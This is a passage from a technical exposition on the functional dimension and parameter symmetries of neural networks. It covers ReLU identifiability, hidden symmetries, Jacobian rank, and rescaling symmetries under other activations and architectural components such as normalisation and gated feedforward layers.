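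These rules depend only on the function, so any two generic settings with the same function have the same visible walls and the same order of layers at each crossing. If one of them satisfies the crossing and linear-region conditions, so does the other, and Rolnick and Körding's reconstruction then applies to both. (The proof uses a slightly stronger crossing condition, which requires a single connected piece of each bent hyperplane to take part in all the crossings.) The rank requirement excludes cancellations like the one among the three reversed neurons, so the signs in the last hidden layer also agree. Hence a generic setting that satisfies both conditions is identifiable among generic settings.

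Without genericity, even the order of the layers can be ambiguous. Grillo and Montúfar give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = min{0, max{x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂}},

whose visible bends are three rays from the point (1, 0). For each ray, there is a network with two hidden layers that computes f and in which that ray comes from the first layer and the other two come from the second.

### Building a network from slabs

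To show that some network satisfies both of the theorem's conditions, Grillo and Montúfar construct one from what they call slab layers. The hyperplanes in a slab layer are nearly parallel and don't meet inside a chosen bounded region, so they cut the region into slabs. One neuron faces the opposite way from the rest, so at least one neuron is on at every input in the region.

For example, on the square where both inputs lie between −2 and 2, let

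h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x₁ + 0.1x₂).

The lines x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 + 0.1x₂ divide the square into three slabs. Only the neuron with output h₂ is on in the left slab, both neurons are on in the middle, and only the neuron with output h₁ is on in the right. A layer with a single neuron couldn't be transparent here, because the neuron would be off on one side of its line.

The next layer has to cross both lines. We can choose one point on each line, say (0, 0) and (1, 0), where the pair (h₁, h₂) equals (0, 1) and (1, 0) respectively. The line through these two pairs is h₁ + h₂ = 1, so a second-layer neuron with total h₁ + h₂ − 1 is zero at both points. Its bent hyperplane rises steeply from the lower left along x₂ = 10x₁ to (0, 0), runs along x₂ = 0 to (1, 0), and goes straight down along x₁ = 1. The slight tilt of 0.1x₂ is needed because without it h₁ + h₂ would equal 1 throughout the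 middle slab. In a slab layer with n neurons, one chosen point on each hyperplane gives n linearly independent lists of outputs, which again determine a single hyperplane for the next layer.

The second layer needs more than one neuron, so the construction uses several slightly shifted and tilted copies of h₁ + h₂ = 1, with one facing the other way. If the changes are small enough, every copy still crosses both first-layer lines, and the copies form another slab layer within the middle slab. A third layer can then cross the second inside the middle slab, a fourth can cross the third inside a still smaller region, and so on. All neurons of a layer are on in the region chosen for the next step. Since every layer has at least two neurons, at least two dimensions of the input are preserved, which is enough for hyperplanes to cross.

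Each layer is also transparent on the full image of the original square, not only on the small region where the crossings occur. This keeps the earlier bends visible and ensures that the linear-region condition holds on the whole square. The crossings and the transparency both survive small changes to the weights, so an open set of settings satisfies both conditions. Every generic setting in this set is identifiable among generic settings, and its functional dimension reaches D − H.

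Grillo and Montúfar compare dimensions to show that these functions have no non-generic settings either. Once rescaling is divided out, the non-generic settings have fewer than D − H dimensions, and so do the functions they compute. The functions from the open set have D − H dimensions, so they can't all belong to that smaller collection. After the settings whose functions belong to it are removed, the remaining settings still contain a nonempty open set, and every setting in it is identifiable among all settings of the architecture. The formula for the dimension doesn't depend on this last step.

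### Layers with a single neuron

If a hidden layer has only one neuron, all later layers depend on the input only through that neuron's output. The bent hyperplanes of later neurons are then sets of inputs where that output takes particular values, and two such sets can't cross. Bends can't cross in networks with one input either, because they are isolated points. The proof doesn't apply to these architectures, but D − H is often still the exact dimension. For example, it is exact for networks with one hidden layer of any width.

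For long chains of single neurons, the functional dimension is less than the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. In *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, Grigsby and colleagues computed the dimension for every architecture of the form 1–1–…–1. Their networks also apply ReLU to the output, but the dimensions are the same without it.

| Widths | D | H | D − H | Largest functional dimension |
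|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1–1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1–1–1–1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 1–1–1–1–1–1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The first neuron in a chain makes the graph flat on one side, and the next can make it flat on the other. The graph then has a sloping piece between two flat pieces, and four numbers describe it: the positions of the two bends and the heights of the two flat pieces. A further neuron can shift, stretch, flip or cut off this graph, but the result always has the same shape or a simpler one.

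Grillo and Montúfar conjectured that some architectures with a layer of width one have no identifiable settings at all. They also conjectured that every architecture has a setting whose function comes from only finitely many settings, up to rescaling and reordering. The 1–1–1–1–1 chain proves the conjecture about identifiable settings and disproves the one about finitely many settings. Every function it computes can also be computed with two hidden neurons. Let h be the output of the second of these, and insert a third neuron with incoming weight 1 and bias t ≥ 0. Since h is never negative, the new neuron returns

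ReLU(h + t) = h + t,

and lowering the output bias by t times the outgoing weight restores the original function. Different values of t lie on different orbits, so every function of the chain has infinitely many settings even after rescaling and reordering.

The same argument works for any network with three consecutive hidden layers of width one, whatever its other widths. Removing one of the three layers doesn't change which functions the network can compute, but it removes two parameters and one hidden neuron, which lowers the upper bound by one. The original network's dimension is therefore less than its own D − H. For other deep architectures with a layer of width one, whether the dimension equals D − H is mostly open. Grillo and Montúfar suspect that the positions of the bends may be fixed while it remains unclear which neuron produced which bend. This ambiguity would be discrete, so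 it wouldn't lower the dimension.

### An open set, but not every setting

The theorem guarantees that a nonempty open set of settings reaches D − H. Such a set has positive volume but can be very small. In the slab construction, each layer tolerates only small changes, and how small depends on the layers before it. Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the set of identifiable settings as an open problem.

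The outputs of a ReLU network are only piecewise polynomial in the parameters, so the Jacobian can reach rank D − H at one setting without reaching it at almost every setting. It reaches this rank when some (D − H) × (D − H) block has a nonzero determinant. Within one piece, that determinant is a polynomial, so if it is nonzero somewhere, it is nonzero almost everywhere in the piece. When a neuron switches at one of the inputs in X, the outputs are given by a different polynomial, and the corresponding determinant may be zero throughout the new piece.

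This already happens in the network 2·ReLU(5·ReLU(3x + 1) + 4), where replacing 4 with −4 lowers the functional dimension from three to two. Neither dimension changes if all five parameters move slightly, so this architecture has both an open set of settings with the full dimension and an open set with a lower one.

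## Parameters at which the dimension is lower still

Reversing four signs takes the small network with one input, two hidden neurons and a ReLU output from its largest functional dimension, five, down to two. The setting that reached five was

ReLU( 3·ReLU(2x + 4) + ReLU(5x − 10) + 7 ).

Reverse the signs of the first neuron's three parameters and of the output bias, and the network becomes

ReLU( −3·ReLU(−2x − 4) + ReLU(5x − 10) − 7 ).

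The first hidden neuron is now on only for x < −2, where it makes the total at the output neuron more negative. Between −2 and 2 both hidden neurons are off and the total is −7. The total becomes positive only beyond x = 3.4, so the function is ReLU(5x − 17), which is determined by its slope and the position of its bend. Grigsby and colleagues introduce functional dimension with a pair of parameter settings that have these two sign patterns.

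Near the second setting the fibre has five dimensions. The first neuron's three parameters can all change freely. The other four affect the function only through v₂w₂ = 5 and v₂b₂ + g = −17, which leaves two more directions. One rescales the second neuron, and the other raises the output bias g while lowering b₂. Rescaling accounts for two of the five directions, one per neuron, and the other three are hidden symmetries. All this depends only on strict inequalities, so it survives small changes to the seven parameters, and an open set of settings has dimension two. (The learning coefficient, which replaces half the parameter count in singular learning theory, is smaller there too.)

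Two parameter settings can compute the same function but have different functional dimensions. In the network v·ReLU(wx + b), the settings (w, b, v) = (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) both give the zero function. At the first, changing v changes the function, so the dimension is one. At the second, the neuron is off at every input and stays off on any finite set of inputs after a small enough change to the parameters, so the dimension is zero.

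### One hidden layer

The ReLU on the output is what makes the drop from five to two possible on an open set. It acts like one more layer and hides part of what happens below it. Without it, a network with one hidden layer has functional dimension D − H at almost every setting, and the exceptions satisfy special equations among the weights. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, lists every way in which two settings of such a network can compute the same function. (Gegenfurtner and colleagues credit Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu with an earlier classification, from 2020.)

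Besides rescaling and reordering, there are three kinds of redundancy that have little to do with ReLU:

- If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights and bias have no effect.
- If the incoming weights and bias of one neuron are a positive multiple of another's, one neuron can do the work of both.
- If a neuron's incoming weights are all zero, its output is constant, and the output bias can absorb it.

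With n inputs and one output, a single zero outgoing weight typically lowers the dimension by n, and a single pair of neurons that could be merged lowers it by n + 1.

The remaining redundancy is the one that let three neurons turn around at once without changing the function. It comes from the identity

σ(x) − σ(−x) = x,

where σ is ReLU. To see why nothing else is possible, suppose two settings compute the same function and subtract one network from the other. The result is a larger network that computes zero, so all its bends must cancel. Once neurons that are positive multiples of each other have been merged, at most two neurons bend along any one hyperplane, and they face opposite ways. Their bends cancel only if they contribute σ(u) − σ(−u), up to a common factor, and this is the linear function u. The linear functions from all such pairs must then add up to zero, together with the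 difference between the output biases. With several outputs, the same test applies to each output separately.

Ramakrishnan gives this example:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6
= ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10.

At the origin both sides equal −6. The three totals on the left add up to −4 everywhere, and the change in the output bias offsets this. The three lines along which the function bends form an ordinary triangle. The example meets all the conditions of a lemma in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that would make the setting identifiable, so the lemma is false as stated.

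Ramakrishnan leaves open whether those conditions at least guarantee local identifiability. This example is locally identifiable by Stock and Gribonval's theorem for one hidden layer, since no two of its neurons are twins. It also has the full functional dimension, 13 − 3 = 10.

### Four mechanisms in deeper networks

Once a network has two or more hidden layers, hidden symmetries can occur without a coincidence among the weights. Grigsby and colleagues describe four mechanisms that produce them.

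The simplest case is a neuron that outputs zero for every input. ReLU outputs are never negative, so this happens to any neuron in the second hidden layer or later whose incoming weights and bias are all negative. If the neuron has n incoming weights and m outgoing ones, small changes to these weights and the bias, n + m + 1 parameters in all, have no effect. Rescaling already accounts for one of these directions, so the dimension falls by a further n + m.

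If each weight and the bias are independently negative with probability one half, a neuron fed by n others has all-negative parameters with probability 1/2^(1+n), which is 1/64 for n = 5 and 1/65,536 for n = 15. The chance that the neuron never switches on is at least this high. The earlier layers usually can't produce every list of nonnegative numbers, so a neuron with some positive weights may also be off for every list they do produce.

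Another possibility is that two neurons in adjacent layers are never on together. The weight between them then has no effect, because either the first neuron sends zero or the second returns zero whatever it receives. For example, let

h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x),

and let a neuron in the second layer have the total −h₁ + 2h₂ − 3. It is on only for x < −1/2, where h₁ is zero, so any other negative number could replace the weight −1. Typically each such pair lowers the dimension by one. It can occur only if the two bent hyperplanes don't cross, since all four combinations of on and off occur around a crossing. Without a crossing one combination is usually missing, and the weight drops out if the missing one is "both on".

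A later layer can also erase bends that earlier layers produced. In the network that computes ReLU(5x − 17), the first hidden neuron bends at x = −2, but the output neuron is off there, so the bend disappears. This example overlaps with the other mechanisms, because the first hidden neuron and the output neuron are never on together and the weight between them has no effect. That weight is the hidden neuron's only outgoing weight, so the neuron's incoming weight and bias have no effect either. Erasing only part of a bend often doesn't lower the dimension, because the visible part still determines where the rest lies.

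The fourth mechanism concerns the image of a layer, meaning the set of all lists of outputs it can produce. Take one input and the first-layer neurons

h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 1).

For positive x, the pair (h₁, h₂) lies on the line h₂ = h₁ + 1. Suppose a second-layer neuron has the total h₁ + h₂ − 3, so that it is on only for x > 1. Replace this total with

(1 + t)h₁ + (1 − t)h₂ − 3 + t.

On the line h₂ = h₁ + 1, this total equals 2h₁ − 2 for every t. For t between 0 and 1, the neuron also stays off for x < 1, so its output doesn't change. At t = 1 it no longer uses h₂. As t varies, the line on which the total is zero rotates around (1, 2), where it meets the line h₂ = h₁ + 1.

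Grigsby and colleagues prove more generally that if the part of the image where a neuron is on lies in a hyperplane, the neuron's own hyperplane can rotate around the intersection of the two. They require the hyperplanes to be in general position and exclude images that run to infinity parallel to the neuron's hyperplane. The part where the neuron is on can easily lie in a hyperplane when a layer is wider than the input, because each linear region of the input space then maps to a piece with fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. A neuron that is on in only one such piece has more parameters than the piece can determine.

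### Neurons that are always on

Gegenfurtner and colleagues found a further symmetry that involves two layers at once. It generalises the chain 2·ReLU(5·ReLU(3x + 1) − 4), where raising one bias and lowering the other left the function unchanged. Suppose the second hidden layer has two neurons, with totals

5h₁ − h₂ − 4 and 2h₁ − 3h₂ − 1.

Neither second-layer neuron can be on unless h₁ is positive. Adding 0.1 to the bias of the first-layer neuron with output h₁ raises h₁ by 0.1 wherever either second-layer neuron is on, and lowering the second-layer biases by 0.5 and 0.2 cancels the effect. A similar adjustment is possible whenever every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron and no other positive incoming parameter. The first-layer neuron's bend then doesn't affect the network's output, so its position can shift.

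Neurons that are always on cause a different kind of redundancy. If all the incoming weights and the bias of a second-layer neuron are positive, its pre-activation is positive at every input, so the neuron stays on the linear part of its activation function. The next layer's biases can then offset a change in this neuron's bias, as in the 1–1–1–1–1 chain, which gives one redundancy beyond rescaling.

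Two such neurons in the same layer give four. Let their totals be z₁ and z₂ and let v₁ and v₂ be their lists of outgoing weights, so that together they contribute v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ to the next layer. Then

v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ = (v₁ − t·v₂)z₁ + v₂(z₂ + t·z₁),

so one can add a multiple of the first neuron to the second and correct the outgoing weights. Doing the same with the neurons exchanged gives another redundancy, and the two biases supply the other two. In the setting that Gegenfurtner and colleagues study, p always-on neurons give p² redundancies beyond rescaling, as long as p is smaller than the widths of the two neighbouring layers.

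In tanh networks with one hidden layer, extra redundancy occurs only when the network has more neurons than it needs. Grillo and Montúfar show that deep ReLU networks can have extra redundancy even without surplus neurons. Their construction needs at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including the output, and at least four in the last hidden layer. Two neurons in the last hidden layer are always on, and the rest are on for some inputs and off for others. The two always-on neurons pass on two independent linear combinations of the previous layer's outputs, and a single always-on neuron could pass on only one, so neither can be dropped. They can still be mixed as above. For an open set of such parameter settings, Grillo and Montúfar conclude that no network with fewer neurons in some hidden layer, and no more in the others, computes the same function.

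They prove this by comparing dimensions. They put the dimension of the set of functions from their construction at two less than the maximum for the architecture, while removing a neuron from a hidden layer lowers the maximum by at least three. But their figure of two counts only the mixing and leaves out the biases, which the output biases can offset. The correct figure is four, which agrees with the p² formula. Removing a neuron lowers the maximum by the combined width of the two neighbouring layers, so the proof still works if those two widths always add up to at least five. If a hidden layer lies between two layers of width two, the comparison no longer proves the claim.

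### How often the maximum is reached

For some networks with two hidden layers, one can work out exactly how common the lower dimensions are. Gegenfurtner and colleagues assume that the first hidden layer has at least two neurons and is no wider than the input. A generic setting then fails to be identifiable exactly when at least one of three things happens in the second hidden layer:

- some neuron's incoming weights and bias are all negative;
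- some neuron's incoming weights and bias are all positive;
- every neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all its other incoming parameters are negative.

All three lower the dimension. If the signs are independent and equally likely, and the hidden layers have widths n₁ and n₂, the share of settings that avoid all three is

(1 − 2^(−n₁))^n₂ − n₁·2^(−n₂(n₁+1)).

Gegenfurtner and colleagues give only upper and lower bounds, but this formula follows directly from their conditions. With five neurons in each hidden layer, the share is about 85 percent, and with ten it is 99 percent.

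Adding another hidden layer seems to change the results drastically. In 2023, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random parameter settings for each of several architectures. The input and all hidden layers had the same width, and there was one output, without a bias. The weights came from a normal distribution with variance 2 divided by the number of incoming connections, a standard way to initialise ReLU networks, and the biases from one with variance 0.01. They estimated the functional dimension at each setting by computing the rank of the Jacobian on normally distributed random inputs, using 100 times as many inputs as the largest possible rank. For width 5 and three hidden layers, the largest possible rank is 80, so they used about 8,000 inputs.

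The table gives the share of settings that reached the maximum. Depth counts layers of weights, so a network of depth 4 has three hidden layers.

| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Neurons whose incoming parameters are all negative explain little of this shortfall. At depth 4 and width 5, ten neurons receive their inputs from a hidden layer. The chance that at least one of them has all-negative incoming parameters is about 15 percent, but 75 percent of the settings fell short. At width 15 the chance is about 0.05 percent, but 34 percent of the settings fell short.

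One likely reason is that the third hidden layer receives only the outputs that the first two can produce, which may be a small subset of the nonnegative vectors. A neuron there can be always off or always on even if its weights have mixed signs. Checking two layers at a time can't detect this. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks with three hidden layers in which the first two layers are identifiable as a pair, and so are the last two, but all three together are not.

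The measurements may also be too low, because a sample of inputs can miss a region where some parameter matters. For example, a second-layer neuron with negative weights and a small positive bias is on only where the first layer's outputs are nearly zero, so its weights affect the function only in a thin strip of input space. Grigsby and colleagues report that their conclusions don't depend on the number of inputs, but adding inputs from the same distribution is a slow way to find such strips. A setting that reaches the maximum in the experiment certainly has full dimension, so the percentages are best read as lower estimates.

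When many parameter settings reached the maximum, the distribution of ranks had several peaks, spaced about one width apart. Grigsby and colleagues doubted that never-active neurons could be responsible, because each one should lower the rank by twice the width. That figure is right for a neuron with as many outgoing weights as incoming ones. But these networks have a single output, so a neuron in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight, and if it is never active the rank falls by the width plus one. Never-active neurons in that layer could therefore produce the peaks, and so could pairs of always-on neurons there, since a pair lowers the rank by the same amount.

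Grigsby and colleagues suggest that width helps because bent hyperplanes are more likely to cross when the input has more dimensions. This fits the result of a second run, in which widening only the hidden layers, with the input dimension fixed at five, slightly lowered the share of parameter settings with full dimension.

These low percentages are consistent with the theorem that the largest functional dimension for these architectures is D − H. The theorem's open set has positive probability under a normal distribution, but that probability can be one percent or much less.

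### The dimension on a finite dataset

Functional dimension is defined using all finite sets of inputs, but training uses a fixed set. For a fixed dataset X, Grigsby and colleagues call the rank of J(X; θ) the batch functional dimension. If X has N inputs and the network has k outputs, the Jacobian has Nk rows, so its rank is at most Nk. With 1,000 training images, the Jacobian of the 784–100–10 network has rank at most 10,000. At least 69,510 of the 79,510 independent directions in parameter space then leave every training output unchanged to first order, and only 100 of them come from rescaling.

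Adding more images raises this limit, but the rank may stay below D − H. If a pixel is black (value zero) in every image, the 100 weights leaving it never affect a training output. The rank is then at most 79,310, the maximum for a network with 783 inputs.

The same rank appears in the theory of training as the rank of the neural tangent kernel matrix,

K = J(X; θ)·J(X; θ)ᵀ.

The matrix K = JJᵀ has a row and a column for each output on each input, and each entry is the dot product of two outputs' gradients with respect to the parameters. The entry measures how much a small gradient step that raises one output would change the other. K and J have the same rank, because if Ku = 0, then ‖Jᵀu‖² = uᵀJJᵀu = 0, so Jᵀu = 0.

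For the network 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1), the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the rows (0, 0, 2, 1), (2, 0, 2, 4) and (0, 2, 2, 5). Their dot products form the matrix

| | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| (1, 0) | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| (0, 1) | 9 | 24 | 33 |

whose determinant is 480, so its rank is three, like that of the Jacobian. Rescaling changes the entries but not the rank. At the equivalent setting (0.6, 0.8, 0.2, 10), for example, the first entry is 100.04 instead of 5.

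If K has full rank Nk, we can produce any small change in the training outputs by making a small change to the parameters. Grillo and Montúfar cite a 2024 result by Karhadkar and colleagues on networks with somewhat more parameters than data points. For most patterns of on and off neurons, the Jacobian has full rank, equal to the number of data points, at some of the parameter settings that produce the pattern.

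In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) tracked the batch functional dimension during training on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They prove that this dimension, the rank on X, depends only on which neurons are on at which inputs, outside a negligible set of parameter settings. The rank can therefore change during training only when some neuron switches at some input. In their experiments, the rank fell during training, and the trained networks had low rank on both training and test images.

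The largest rank over all possible inputs, by contrast, stayed close to the number of parameters. The rank could also reach its maximum on corrupted or highly random inputs. The low rank on digits therefore depends on both the network and the data. A trained network may have nearly as many degrees of freedom as its architecture allows, though many of them may affect only inputs that look nothing like digits.

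This is compatible with the initialisation experiment, where few deep networks reached the maximum of D − H, because a rank can be close to the number of parameters without equalling that maximum. Take a 784–100–100–10 network, with 89,610 parameters and a maximum of 89,410, in which ten neurons of the second hidden layer never switch on. Each lowers the dimension by 100 + 10 = 110. If nothing else is redundant, the functional dimension is 88,310, which is 1,100 below the maximum but still 98.5 percent of the parameter count.

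## Counts for other activations and architectures

A ReLU network loses one direction per hidden neuron because positive factors pass through the activation. Other activations let other changes through, and the count changes accordingly. Write the totals of a layer with n neurons as a vector z, and suppose that A and B are invertible n × n matrices with

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z,

where σ acts on each entry separately. Let W and b be the layer's incoming weights and biases and V its outgoing weights. Replacing them with AW, Ab and VB⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged, because

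VB⁻¹σ(AWx + Ab) = VB⁻¹Bσ(Wx + b) = Vσ(Wx + b).

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calls the set of all such A the intertwiner group of the activation. For ReLU, this group consists of all products of a permutation matrix and a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Only the n diagonal entries can vary continuously, so the layer's symmetries reduce the dimension of the parameter space by n.

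Leaky ReLU has the same group as ReLU unless its slope for negative inputs is 1. At that slope it is the identity function, so every invertible matrix commutes with it and the dimension of the group rises from n to n². For any other slope, rescaling removes one direction per hidden neuron, as with ReLU. A leaky neuron can't become inactive like a ReLU neuron, because its output is nonzero when its total is negative. But if its total never changes sign, it acts as a linear neuron and has the same redundancies as an always-on ReLU neuron.

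### Why tanh and GELU have no continuous rescaling

A continuous rescaling of a single neuron requires σ(ct) = φ(c)σ(t) for all c near 1, with some function φ. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

tσ′(t) = pσ(t), where p = φ′(1).

The solutions are a constant times tᵖ for positive t and a possibly different constant times |t|ᵖ for negative t. ReLU and leaky ReLU have p = 1. Tanh levels off at 1 without being constant, so it can't be a power, and its only nontrivial rescaling factor is −1.

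GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, is tΦ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A rescaling would need the ratio tσ′(t)/σ(t) to be constant, but for GELU it is 1 in the limit at t = 0, about 1.29 at t = 1, and close to 1 again for large t. Mixing several neurons doesn't give a symmetry either, because the group for GELU contains only permutation matrices multiplied by diagonal ones, as *Relative Representations* (2024) notes. Rescaling therefore removes nothing from the parameter count of a tanh or GELU network.

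GELU nearly has the rescaling symmetry when its inputs are large. GELU(20) is almost exactly twice GELU(10), while GELU(2) is 2.32 times GELU(1). A GELU neuron whose pre-activations are usually large has a direction in parameter space along which the function changes very little, but this doesn't lower the rank of the Jacobian.

### Polynomial networks

For the activation xʳ, rescaling multiplies a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divides its outgoing weights by cʳ. For example, with r = 2 and c = 2, 2(3x₁ + 4x₂)² becomes 0.5(6x₁ + 8x₂)², which is the same function. The factor c may also be negative, which adds discrete symmetries, but each hidden neuron still has only one continuous rescaling direction.

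The outputs of a network with polynomial activations are polynomials in the weights, rather than piecewise polynomials as in a ReLU network, so the functional dimension is the same for almost every choice of weights.

Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, study these networks mainly without biases. They show that the dimension equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons exactly when a typical function comes from only finitely many settings, up to rescaling and reordering. Either of two conditions is enough:

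- The widths never increase and are at least two, except that there may be a single output. Squares suffice if there are two or more outputs, while with one output the last activation needs degree three.
- The input and hidden layers have any widths of at least two, and a hidden layer with n neurons has an activation of degree at least 2n − 1.

Both follow from a theorem that reduces deep networks to networks with one hidden layer. We divide the network into overlapping pairs of adjacent weight layers and, in each pair, reduce the number of inputs to the smallest width up to that point. If every pair then has the finiteness property, so does the whole network.

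Squares with one output are an exception because they allow rotations. For any two totals u and v and any angle t,

u² + v² = (u cos t + v sin t)² + (v cos t − u sin t)²,

so two hidden neurons can turn into each other continuously. With three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, there are 8 weights and D − H is 6, but the dimension is 5. With a second output, a rotation would have to preserve two different combinations of the squares at once, and typically none does.

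A 1995 theorem in algebraic geometry by Alexander and Hirschowitz gives the complete list of exceptions for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2025) restates it for neural networks. Besides cases with the activation x², there are four isolated exceptions. One has three inputs, five hidden neurons and the activation x⁴. Subtracting the number of hidden neurons, 5, from the number of weights, 20, gives 15, which is also the number of coefficients of a fourth-degree form in three variables, but the dimension is 14.

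The list leaves out architectures that can compute every polynomial of their degree, although their dimension may also be less than D − H. With two inputs and a squaring activation, the output is always a linear combination of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Such a network with ten hidden neurons has 30 weights, so D − H is 20, but the dimension is 3.

Massarenti and Mella also give a second proof for degrees of at least 2n − 1. They compute the derivative of the parameter-to-function map directly and show that, at typical weights, it vanishes only in the directions of rescalings. Their formula is lower by one per output because they ignore a constant factor in each output. For networks with at least two outputs, they prove that a typical function determines its weights up to rescaling and reordering. Usevich and colleagues had conjectured this for a wider range of deep networks.

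Biases raise the sufficient degree to 2n + 1 but allow layers with a single neuron. By a corollary of Usevich and colleagues, the chain 1–1–1–1–1 with cubic activations reaches dimension D − H = 5, whereas with ReLU it reaches only 4.

### Linear layers

In a linear network with m inputs, r hidden neurons, n outputs and no biases, the function is the matrix product W₂W₁. As in the linear network that Kühn and Rosenow studied, any invertible r × r matrix G can go in between, since

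(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁) = W₂W₁.

Take r no larger than m or n. If W₁ and W₂ have rank r, the equation GW₁ = W₁ forces G to be the identity, so the r² entries of G give r² independent directions. Any two such factorisations of the same matrix also differ by some G, so there are no others. Of the r(m + n) weights,

r(m + n) − r² = r(m + n − r)

degrees of freedom remain, which is the dimension of the set of n × m matrices of rank r. For m = 4, n = 3 and r = 2, that is 10 out of 14. Subtracting only the hidden neurons would leave 12.

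Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, write out the four symmetry directions for m = n = r = 2. Two rescale the hidden neurons, one rotates the neurons into each other, and one mixes them using hyperbolic sine and cosine. This leaves four of the eight degrees of freedom in the weights, one for each entry of the matrix product.

Biases in the hidden layer add r more directions, because the output biases can offset any change to them.

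The survey by Zhao and colleagues includes radial activations, which multiply the whole vector z by a number that depends only on its length. Rotating z doesn't change its length, so rotating before the activation gives the same result as rotating after it. A hidden layer of width r therefore loses r(r − 1)/2 dimensions to this symmetry. For r > 3, this is more than the r lost with ReLU and less than the r² lost with the identity.

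### Shared weights and residual connections

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, a filter, at every position of an image. The outputs of one filter form a feature map, and each entry of the map is a neuron. Because these neurons all use the same weights, they must have the same rescaling factor, which leaves one rescaling direction per feature map. Meng and colleagues also state their theorem on the rank of the path matrix in this form, with H counting feature maps instead of neurons.

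For example, a layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels on a colour image with three channels has 64 × (27 + 1) = 1,792 parameters, and rescaling removes 64 dimensions, one per filter. If the image and the feature maps are each 32 × 32 pixels, the layer has 65,536 neurons, so subtracting one dimension per neuron would give a negative result.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the symmetry on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They mixed the feature maps of one layer with a random matrix, froze that layer and all earlier ones, and trained the rest for 50 more passes through the data. When the matrix was a permutation with positive scaling factors, the later layers could compensate, and accuracy fell much less than after a random rotation.

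A residual connection adds the output of one layer to that of a later layer, channel by channel. It acts like a weight fixed at 1, so the two neurons it links must have the same rescaling factor. Godfrey and colleagues therefore require all layers joined by residual connections to use the same matrix A.

Suppose a ReLU network has an initial layer of 64 neurons followed by three blocks of the form ReLU(h + V·ReLU(Wh)), with 64 neurons inside each block. It has 4 × 64 neurons on the main path and 3 × 64 inside the blocks, or 448 in total. The layers on the main path share the same 64 rescaling factors, while each neuron inside the blocks has its own, so rescaling removes 64 + 192 = 256 directions.

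Making the residual connections trainable, with one weight per channel, would add 192 parameters. It would also free the rescaling factors and remove 192 more directions, so the reduced dimension would stay the same. As long as these weights are positive, fixing them at 1 is another way of choosing a neuron's scale.

### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation takes each neuron's total, subtracts its mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying the incoming weights by c > 0 also multiplies the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation by c, so the result is the same and the outgoing weights don't have to change. The layer usually then multiplies the result by a trainable gain and adds a trainable shift before applying ReLU. Multiplying the gain and shift by another positive factor and dividing the outgoing weights by it also leaves the network's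 output unchanged.

Despite these extra symmetries, the number of degrees of freedom is the same as without normalisation. Take a ReLU neuron with 100 incoming and 50 outgoing weights. With a bias it has 151 parameters, and rescaling removes one, leaving 150. Batch normalisation adds a gain and a shift, which makes 153. It removes the scale of the incoming weights and the bias, which disappears when the mean is subtracted, and the ordinary rescaling removes one more, so 150 remain. (This treats the whole training set as one batch, so that the mean and standard deviation depend only on the weights.)

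Layer normalisation takes the mean and standard deviation over the neurons of a layer for a single example. Only a scale factor common to the whole layer cancels, so rescaling removes one direction per layer. RMSNorm, a simpler version that omits the mean, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Both usually then multiply each entry by a trainable gain. Shirodkar (2026) points out in *Dead-Direction Conditioners* that each gain can grow if the weights that multiply that entry in the next matrix shrink to compensate, which removes one direction per gain.

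### Gated feedforward layers

A transformer, the architecture of current language models, keeps a vector of d numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), where d is the model width. Each block of the network adds the outputs of two layers to this vector. The attention layer combines information from different tokens, and the feedforward layer processes each token separately.

Models in the style of Meta's Llama use a gated feedforward layer called SwiGLU. Hidden unit j has three weight vectors g, u and v and contributes

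SiLU(g·x)·(u·x)·v

to the output, where SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). SiLU isn't a power, so g has no free scale. But u·x is linear, and one can multiply u by c and divide v by c. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) verifies that this leaves the layer's output exactly the same for every input. The factor can also be negative, since *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) allows any invertible diagonal matrix between the linear branch and the output matrix.

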